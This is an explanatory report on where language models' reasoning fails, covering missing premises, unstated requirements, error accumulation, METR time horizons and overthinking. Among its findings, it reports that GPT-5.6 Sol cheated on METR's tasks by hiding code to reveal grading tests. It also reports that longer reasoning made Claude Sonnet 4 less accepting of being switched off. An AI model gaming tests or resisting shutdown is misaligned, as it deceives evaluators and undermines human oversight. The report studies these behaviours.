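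Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested twelve models on a multilingual version of GSM-Symbolic, giving each model 22 problems in up to nine languages. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 70.2% right. Among the models that Beesetty ran locally, those with reasoning training averaged 43.0% and the others 10.1%. The models also differed in other ways, and scores on altered problems alone are not enough to measure how much the alterations lowered accuracy. Still, the gap is large enough that reasoning training probably helps.

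Beesetty also found errors introduced when the problems were translated. Any test that alters existing puzzles runs this risk, and a faulty puzzle can make a model's reasoning look less reliable than it is.

Having the model write code only partly fixes this. A program will work through the river puzzle without error, but the model has to write the rules into it first, and it can still write in the familiar rule about the boat.

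### A premise that is missing or false

Suppose the warehouse question did not say how many lamps each of the 17 boxes holds. Nobody could then work out the number of full crates. A model that assumes 12 lamps per box will calculate 17 × 12 = 204, subtract the 38 broken lamps, divide by 5 and report 33 full crates. Every step is correct except the assumption, which the model may never mention.

The way developers train reasoning models may encourage them to answer problems that have no solution. Reinforcement learning relies on checkable answers, so nearly all the problems used at that stage have a solution, and the model gets little practice in noticing when one doesn't.

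There is less evidence on this kind of mistake than on the others, and it is older. Song and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 that found models are susceptible to unsolvable or faulty word problems. None covers the leading models of late 2026.

Beesetty found a more recent case by accident. The Bengali and Chinese translations of two related problems had dropped a clause that the answer depended on. The models solved the problems as written, and their answers did not match the key. Beesetty had asked Claude Sonnet 5 to diagnose the errors. Although it was given both the question and the key, it attributed the mismatch to the models' reasoning. On these two problems, it reported one reasoning fault 4.18 times as often as native speakers who judged the same answers, compared with 1.17 times as often on the other problems.

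Sonnet had also accepted a false premise, which was that the answer key belonged to the question. It did so partly because its instructions told it to grade against that key. But a person who uses one model to check another is likely to give similar instructions.

Search can help with a false premise when the truth is on record and the model treats the premise as uncertain enough to look up. It can't supply a number that only the user knows. It is less clear whether more thinking helps, because a longer reasoning trace gives a model more chances to detect missing information but also more chances to guess at it.

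### What the person asking wanted

A German grocery chain has €12 billion in revenue and is close to its debt limit. Its board wants revenue to grow by 20% in five years and the profit margin to rise from 6% to 7%. An AI model had to write a one-page memo recommending whether the chain should open 300 stores in Italy, enter a joint venture there, or invest mainly in its German stores. The model correctly calculated that the chain could borrow only another €360 million, while the Italian stores would cost €1.45 billion, and it recommended investing in Germany.

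Two experts graded the memo against a checklist of eight requirements. One gave it 2 out of 8, and the other gave it 1.5. The memo left out the total investment its recommendation would need, the year-by-year breakdown of that investment, and the political and reputational risk of cutting jobs through automation, all of which the checklist asked for.

The question asked for a one-page recommendation and did not mention the investment figures. An experienced adviser may know that a board will want them, and *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) set out to measure this kind of unstated professional standard. But a checklist can also contain one expert's preferences. The two graders of this memo differed widely on other points, with one giving it 5 out of 5 for communication and the other 2.

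Claude Fable 5 did best of six models on 413 such questions, written by 47 professionals. It solved 56.9%, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and the weakest model solved 18.4%. A question counted as solved if the answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality. The researchers also had a human expert's answer for 33 of the questions. The human answers met this standard on 92.4% of these, and Fable 5's answers met it on 39.4%.

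That comparison favours the humans, because the people who wrote the answers had also written the questions and the checklists. In a fairer comparison, blind graders ranked the answers by preference and put the human one first 74% of the time. The questions were also harder for models than a random sample would be, because authors had to rewrite each one, about 30 times on average, until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the question's checklist. This probably explains part of why the stronger Fable 5 met 61.9% of the checklist items on EuroExec, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% on the business school cases that Patel and colleagues used.

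One question that Arnal and colleagues rejected as too easy asked which European country a software company should expand into, within caps on spending and hiring. The checklist mostly required the answer to respect the limits in the question and to be consistent, and Haiku met 96% of it on average. Even a weak model can often satisfy requirements that the question spells out. A person who can write the checklist into the prompt may therefore avoid much of the problem, but the people who most need the advice often can't write one.

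Reinforcement learning offers little help here, because no program can check a requirement that nobody has written down. A model may even learn to satisfy its graders in ways that serve the user worse. Zvi Mowshowitz raises this concern about GPT-6.2 Astra in his newsletter, thezvi. He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he thought models had overcome. Most of the reactions he collected were negative, although several people who used the model for mathematics were delighted with it. These early opinions suggest that this kind of mistake does not necessarily become less common as models get better at hard problems.

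Arnal and colleagues ran each model only at its default settings, so they can't say whether more thinking would have helped. The models also had no tools or files. In a real company, an agent that could read earlier board memos might learn some of what the board expects.

### Does the sorting hold up?

Song and colleagues instead divide failures into those of intuitive judgement, formal logic and reasoning about the physical world. They also ask whether a failure is fundamental to how models work, limited to one field of application, or a robustness problem, meaning that small changes to a task disrupt otherwise adequate performance. Many failures in the survey are both fundamental and robustness problems.

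Most of the survey's examples can be sorted by what the model lacks, though some fall into unexpected categories. Models have trouble counting the letters in a word partly because they receive text as tokens rather than letters, so this is a misreading of the input even though no picture is involved. Tests of whether a model can infer what other people believe show that models rely on familiar problems. According to the survey, o1-mini could solve many of the standard versions, but models' reasoning on such tests still broke down after simple changes.

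Models can also fail when they have all the information they need. They can give different answers when someone reorders or rephrases the same information. The survey also covers the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". It lists long multiplication as a fundamental weakness too, but written steps and calculators handle that well, so it hardly belongs among the mistakes that persist.

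A more basic difficulty is that people and models disagree about which category a mistake belongs in. Beesetty tried to measure how often models notice a required part of a problem and then drop or misuse it, but 50.1% of the failures showed signs of more than one category. The software gave each failure the first label that matched, so the share of all failures labelled as dropped or misused requirements ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order in which it tried the labels.

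Beesetty then compared Sonnet's labels with those of native speakers using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.932 for whether an answer was correct, but 0.093 for whether the failure belonged to this category. Two people labelling the same clear cases agreed fairly well (0.659). When Sonnet received the instructions the people had used, its agreement with the second group of people rose from 0.147 to 0.636, so much of the disagreement had come from the wording of the definition.

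Sorting errors by what the model lacks has the same weakness. When a model endorses an unsupported finding in FrontierMat, it may lack the fact, or it may have misjudged how much evidence is needed. Any claim that, say, 40% of a model's errors come from missing knowledge would therefore need careful checking. It is safer to supply what seems to be missing and see whether the model then answers correctly. If an accurate count of the nodes, the fact, the deleted clause or the list of requirements corrects the answer, the model lacked that piece of information.

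### Failures that later models no longer show

Many of the best-known failures come from models that hardly anyone still uses. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles became complex enough. Critics objected to the design of the experiment. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the result came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest models.

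Bubeck works for the company that makes these models, and the article gives no test results to support his claim. Even if he is right, his claim covers only the failure that Apple described. GPT-5.5, the first model he considers free of that failure, solved 10.6% of ActiveVision and about half of EuroExec.

The AI critic Gary Marcus takes the opposite view in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, citing the survey by Song and colleagues as evidence that the latest systems still have major problems with reasoning. But the survey collects published findings without rerunning the tests. Most of the studies it cites date from 2023 to 2025, and it reports clear progress on some of the tasks. It can show that a failure was once common, but not that GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 still has it.

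Song and colleagues see the same gap and call for benchmarks that keep historically difficult cases, add newly discovered ones, and test each new generation of models on all of them. This would show whether a failure had disappeared or researchers had just stopped writing about it.

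## Why do mistakes build up over long tasks?

Even if a model rarely makes mistakes, it can be likely to fail when a task is long enough. A model that misreads one invoice in a hundred will usually get a single invoice right. But if it has to carry a running balance through a hundred invoices, one misreading anywhere can make the final balance wrong.

### The basic formula

Suppose a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that an error on one step has no bearing on the next, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing the whole task correctly is then

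p × p × … × p = p^n.

This is the formula for pass^k with steps in place of runs. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps correctly 37% of the time, and raising per-step accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 90%.

The formula also works in reverse. To find the longest task that a model completes with probability s, set p^n = s and solve for n:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Right on each step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 99% success |
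|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that tests made of short questions understate progress. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on such a test, yet it allows tasks ten times as long. The table also shows that the possible task length depends heavily on the success rate a user needs. A model that is right on 99.9% of steps can do 693 of them if failing half the time is acceptable, but only 10 if the whole task has to succeed 99% of the time.

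### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that errors are independent, permanent and equally likely at every step. Real tasks break all three assumptions, sometimes in ways that make the model more likely to succeed than the formula predicts.

Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on average. If every 100-step task contains one step that the model always fails, it will never complete a task, although the formula gives it a 37% chance. If the difficulty varies between tasks instead, the model does better than the formula predicts. For example, if it gets every step right on half of all tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half, it completes 57% of the 100-step tasks. GPT-6 Astra did better than the formula predicted on Humanity's First Exam for the same reason.

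Agents can also complete longer tasks if they correct their own mistakes. If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, its rate of uncorrected mistakes falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A programming agent can often find its mistakes by running tests and reading the error messages. An agent that adds up invoices has no similar way to find them unless someone gives it a figure to check the total against.

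### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the chance of an error stays constant over a long task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The instructions supplied the plan and the knowledge, so the models only had to carry out the steps.

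The first experiment used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without thinking. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its tasks correctly. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an inherited error did not count as a new one. The two remaining possible causes were the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes already in it.

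Sinha and colleagues separated the effects of task length and earlier errors by rewriting the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record had no errors, so length mattered, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free record, but they also got worse when it contained errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict how a text continues, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

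Thinking removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a record of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each new turn afresh. Removing earlier turns from the record helped the non-thinking models as well, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

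This is good evidence that thinking can stop one mistake from making the next more likely, although it comes from a single family of 2025 models and a very simple task. But thinking doesn't undo the first mistake. If an agent enters a wrong figure in a spreadsheet and uses it later, its final report will be wrong even if it makes no other mistakes.

Thinking also let models carry out many more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out its steps, DeepSeek-V3 could not add up even four, while R1, its reasoning version, could add up more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. The basic formula implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro made one error in about 540 steps and GPT-5 one in about 9,750. On a test of single steps, they would have scored 99.8% and 99.99%,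 which most readers would consider about equal.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, ran the 2025 Apple study that reported a collapse in accuracy on long puzzles. They used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
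- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line have to swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each colour.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A simulator checked every move. The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. Models without thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but worse on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which differed from model to model, all of them scored close to zero. As they approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, even though most were far below their token limit.

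The basic formula predicts some of this collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate produces a sudden drop in the success rate. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, seven disks (127 moves) 28% of the time and eight disks (255 moves) 8% of the time. With ten disks it would almost never succeed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces contained almost no correct solutions to Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks.

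Sinha and colleagues read Apple's result this way. They point out that the models must have known the right plan, because they followed it for many moves before failing. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help, which fits this reading, because a plan is little help to a model that already has one. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles, or why they performed inconsistently from one puzzle to another. Shojaee and colleagues take these as signs of a deeper limit on how the models reason.

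Critics, including Opus and Lawsen (2025) in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the tallest towers needed more output than the models could produce and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The output objection is only partly convincing. Claude and DeepSeek had a limit of 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, 13 disks (8,191 moves) would exceed that limit, but eight disks would need only about 2,500 tokens for the final list. The limit can explain failures on the tallest towers, but it is unlikely to explain those at eight disks unless the models wrote out the moves many times while reasoning.

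The objection about River Crossing is stronger. Apple used a boat for three people whenever there were more than three pairs, and six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that size. A score of zero on those puzzles does not measure a model's reasoning, and a model that called them impossible would have been right. The other three puzzles do not have this flaw.

There is little direct evidence of how newer models do on these puzzles, apart from Bubeck's claim about GPT-5.5 and its successors. The addition task allows a rough comparison. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps on that task, slightly more than the 2,047 moves needed for a tower of 11 disks. If GPT-5 moved disks as accurately as it adds numbers, it would solve the 11-disk tower about four times in five. A model that can run code doesn't need this accuracy, because a few lines of code can solve a tower of any height.

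### A million steps without an error

A much weaker model has solved a far taller tower without writing such a program. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended thinking, to solve a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has effectively no chance of making that many moves without an error.

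The researchers used a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The prompt did not include the text of earlier calls, so earlier mistakes could not make new ones more likely. In trials, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased, which is what the basic formula assumes.

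A constant error rate of one in a thousand would still have ruined the attempt about a thousand times over. The software therefore asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

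For p = 99.9% and a lead of three, the vote picks the wrong move about one time in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of two lowers that chance to about 35%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Most were, but a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens. In this task, an unusually long answer was a sign that the model had become confused.

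The system made no errors in over a million moves. This shows that a high error rate per step does not have to limit the length of a task, provided that someone can divide the task into small steps and that, at each step, the model is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. Voting can't correct a step on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the strategy, and they distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to find one. Larger steps would quickly make the method too expensive, because two runs seldom agree exactly on a long sequence of moves.

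Many long tasks are hard to divide in this way. In debugging a complex program, for example, each fix can reveal a problem that nobody knew about when the work began.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

Since such tasks have no obvious number of steps, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their length by how long a skilled person takes to do them. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays professionals to do the task and records their times. It then has an AI agent attempt each task, usually six times, and fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as the human time increases. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

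METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's chance of success also differs from one two-hour task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

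### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's curves. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This is the basic formula with minutes in place of steps. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

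0.5^(t / T₅₀).

Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, it gives

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀.

The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

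Ord found that this fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which needs one more parameter. It fits later models less well. The table compares the prediction with the 80% horizons from METR's original set of tasks. The 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
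|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. It could do many tasks that take people hours but still failed a fifth of those that take less than half an hour.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

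Part of the gap may come from how METR measures it. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work described its limits in a note (METR, 2026). The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With a constant failure rate, even the bottom of that range implies an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is longer than the measured 27 minutes, but that measurement is uncertain too.

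METR also reads both horizons off a single curve with two parameters, which cannot fit short and long tasks independently. If a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the model has not become worse at short tasks.

The gap could also arise because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent might fail at a constant rate throughout each task, but have a 50% horizon of half an hour on one kind of task and 20 hours on another. If a test contains equal numbers of both kinds at every length, the agent's overall 50% horizon is just under two hours and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, the same as for GPT-5. Most of its failures on short tasks come from the kind it is bad at.

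In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his earlier claim that the failure rate is constant, after a more flexible model gave falling rates for every AI agent in METR's data. On this view, an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. People's failure rates seemed to fall even faster, perhaps because people are better at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord was puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose failure rate appeared to fall no faster than other models' despite the large gap between its time horizons.

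If an agent's failure rate falls during a task, its supervisor should watch the beginning most closely. If tasks simply differ in difficulty, getting through the first hour only means the agent is probably working on an easier one.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. As in the example with two kinds of task, a mixture of constant failure rates can produce the same curve as a falling rate. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish them. If failure rates are constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the horizon for one. If failure rates fall during a task, the horizon for four successes should be even shorter.

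The measured horizon for four successes is longer than either explanation predicts. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon for one success was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long, averaged over models. He cites another in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. In his own analysis, the results for five leading models on METR's original tasks were inconsistent with a failure rate that is constant or falls on average. On the newer tasks, whether the results were inconsistent with such a rate depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

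Zhao's test assumes, among other things, that the difficulty of tasks varies in the same way at every length. He cautions that the results could mean either that failure rates rise during a task or that the time a task takes humans is a loose measure of its difficulty for a model. Either way, the results give little support to the idea that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The high agreement between runs suggests that much of the failure on METR's tasks is systematic. If so, dividing work into shorter tasks will help less than the basic formula implies, because the agent will still nearly always fail some kinds of short task.

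### Beyond 80%

A user who wants to leave work unchecked may need a success rate of 99% or more, and nobody has measured horizons (the task lengths at which a model achieves a given success rate) at that level. The 99% horizon for Opus 4.5 would be about four minutes if its failure rate were constant, but about seven seconds if its success rate followed an S-shaped curve like METR's, drawn through its 50% and 80% horizons. Ord calls these horizons deeply uncertain.

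More data of the same quality would not be enough to measure a 99% horizon. METR estimates in its note that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### The latest horizons

By early 2026, the best models were also becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR had moved to a larger set called Time Horizon 1.1, on which Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described this set as nearly saturated. A horizon is hard to estimate when a model fails few of the tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that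 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The next difficulty was cheating. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. METR (2026) says that the measured horizon depends heavily on how evaluators detect and treat such attempts. When a model cheats, an automatic check can also count a failed task as a success.

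METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had to add much longer tasks to its suite because a working week is well beyond the old limit of 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

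These figures apply to self-contained software tasks with clear criteria for success. According to METR's note, an earlier comparison found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), a commentary based on internal data from OpenAI and Google, argues that METR's horizons also greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can do. It reports that the horizon for OpenAI's own work, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. METR's findings are consistent with this, since its agents did worse on messier tasks and when graders judged the work as a whole rather than by an automatic test.

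## When does thinking longer make the answer worse?

Reasoning models' traces are usually longer for wrong answers than for right ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* reports that DeepSeek-R1-32B, when it stopped on its own, got 71.9% of mathematics problems right if it wrote fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% if it wrote more than 12,000. This doesn't show that the extra thinking did any damage, because models write more on harder problems and would get more of those wrong at any length.

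The same distortion affects graphs of accuracy against thinking budget if researchers average only over the traces still running at each point. Suppose four traces are running and three of them have reached the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. Two of those three then finish. One of the two remaining traces has the right answer, so accuracy is now 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, use this example and show that any such fall is the sum of two parts:

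change in the curve = change in the answers of traces still running + change in which traces are still running.

They measured both parts for a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the competition problems in MATH-500. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the curve fell by 8.3 points. Better answers from the traces still running raised it by 8.5 points, but the departure of easier problems lowered it by 16.8. Zhou and colleagues made eleven such comparisons with six small models. Answers from the remaining traces improved on average in all eleven, though the gain in the comparison with the longest budget was within the margin of error.

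### Holding the problem fixed

To show that longer thinking makes answers worse, researchers have to vary how long a model reasons about the same problems. They can set different thinking budgets, or force the model to continue when it would otherwise stop. They can also cut a finished reasoning trace at successive points and make the model answer from what it has written so far. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding the line "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" to each partial trace. The results show when the model first had the right answer and whether it kept it.

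Some studies instead ask a model the same question several times and compare its shorter traces with its longer ones. This holds difficulty constant, but the model still determines the length of each trace. Metel and colleagues report that the developers of s1 suspect a model that starts badly writes more as it tries to recover. In that case, the early mistake made the trace longer, and stopping the model sooner would not have helped.

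### Tasks designed to show harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. They tested nine models from 2025 or shortly before, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. In one set of experiments, they asked for a particular thinking budget or effort level. In another, they let each model answer every question five times and ranked the answers by length.

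The simplest task was counting two objects. A question might read: "You have an apple and an orange. There is a 40% chance that the apple is a Braeburn and a 70% chance that the orange is from Spain. Calculate how many fruits you have." The answer is 2. A model that answers immediately will usually get this right, but one that keeps reasoning may look for a use for the percentages, multiply them to get 28%, and try to work that into the count. In the traces that Gema and colleagues read, models often started with the distracting details, then considered the simple answer, and finally returned to the details. They tended to try to use all the information in the prompt, which works well on most problems.

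With little or no reasoning, Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, and to about 80% when the distractors were snippets of Python code. R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five numerical distractors. This drop appeared only when the researchers compared R1's own shorter and longer answers. o3's accuracy was fairly stable, and it improved with more effort on the Python version.

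A variant imitated famous puzzles. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and then asked how many rooms there were. Models often began by noting the resemblance and then applied the mathematics of the paradox. They make the same mistake when they ferry the goat back and forth in a boat that holds everyone. On these questions, extra reasoning made the problem worse for Opus 4 and R1. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, probably because the distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise.

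In another task, the models predicted students' grades from lifestyle details. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model predicted better and most of the drift disappeared.

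The last task used 200 logic puzzles in which a list of clues determines, say, who lives in which house. Opus 4, o3 and R1 did worse in their longer attempts at the same puzzle. In the shortest traces, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and kept rechecking earlier deductions. But results were mixed when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its budget grew, and most of o3's changes were within the margin of error. The puzzles are therefore weaker evidence than the counting questions that longer reasoning does harm, because a bad start could explain both the length of an attempt and its wrong answer.

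Longer reasoning also changed some of the attitudes models expressed. When asked whether it was content to be switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave accepting answers 60% of the time with the least reasoning and 47% with the most. o3's rate rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. A developer who tests a model only with little reasoning could miss such a change.

Gema and colleagues found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic word problems (GSM8K, ASDiv and MultiArith) or on GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant information to such problems. A distracting detail is therefore not enough by itself to make longer reasoning harmful. They designed their own tasks to produce the effect, so their results show that it can happen but are little guide to how often it does in normal use.

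### Right answers that models abandon

On ordinary problems, the main concern is that a model will reach the right answer and then change it. *When More Thinking Hurts* describes a case from the AIME competition. After 4,000 tokens, R1-32B had correctly counted 220 possibilities. By 8,000 tokens, it had changed its answer to 198 after reasoning that it might have counted some twice.

The researchers read 80 such changes. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried a second valid method and made a mistake. In the other 10, its writing became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason. They also found that easy problems reach this stage sooner. On MATH-500, accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens for the easiest problems and at about 8,000 for the hardest.

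The study's evidence for an overall loss is weaker. It used the same 60 AIME problems at every budget, so the fall in accuracy cannot be due to easier problems dropping out of the sample. But R1-32B's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, which is about half a problem. The paper also reports that beyond 7,000 tokens, changes from right to wrong outnumber changes from wrong to right. Those counts cannot all be correct, because each is supposed to include every change from a given budget up to the maximum. The count should therefore shrink as the starting budget rises, but the number of changes from right to wrong grows from 31 to 83.

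Caldarella and colleagues looked for correct answers that five open models reached and then abandoned while reasoning about pictures. If each model had stopped the first time it had the right answer, its accuracy would have been nearly 10 points higher on average. The researchers then had another model, Qwen3.6-35B, examine 4,842 traces that went wrong. It compared the last correct point in each trace with the final answer and named the main cause of the change. The causes were mostly visual and logical errors. Arithmetic slips were not the most common cause for any model on any test.

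In one visual error, a model counting bricks had the right answer, 6, but then wrongly concluded that two bricks were missing on the right-hand side and ended on 5. In a logical error, a model was asked what would decrease if the gulls disappeared from a food web. It correctly answered krill but later switched to herring, even though, by its own explanation, herring would increase. Some caution about these labels is warranted, since Beesetty's tests showed that a model and human readers can disagree widely about the cause of a mistake, but examples like these are hard to classify differently.

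### How much accuracy is at stake

A gain of 10 points would be large, but it depends on an ideal stopping rule that knows the right answer. Such a rule also gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model has no idea how to answer a question with four options, and researchers make it answer at ten points in its trace. If each answer is an independent guess, the chance that at least one is right is

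1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94%.

If a model guesses the right answer by luck and then changes it, the model will appear to have found the answer and abandoned it. Caldarella and colleagues report that abandoned correct answers were about twice as common on questions without answer options, where a guess seldom succeeds. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all of these cases, though the two kinds of question may differ in other ways.

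Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced the role of luck by sampling 16 answers at every point in a trace. They tested six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, accuracy at the end of a trace was 9.03 points below its highest value along the way. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, so this is still an overestimate. The size of the loss also varied greatly between tests:

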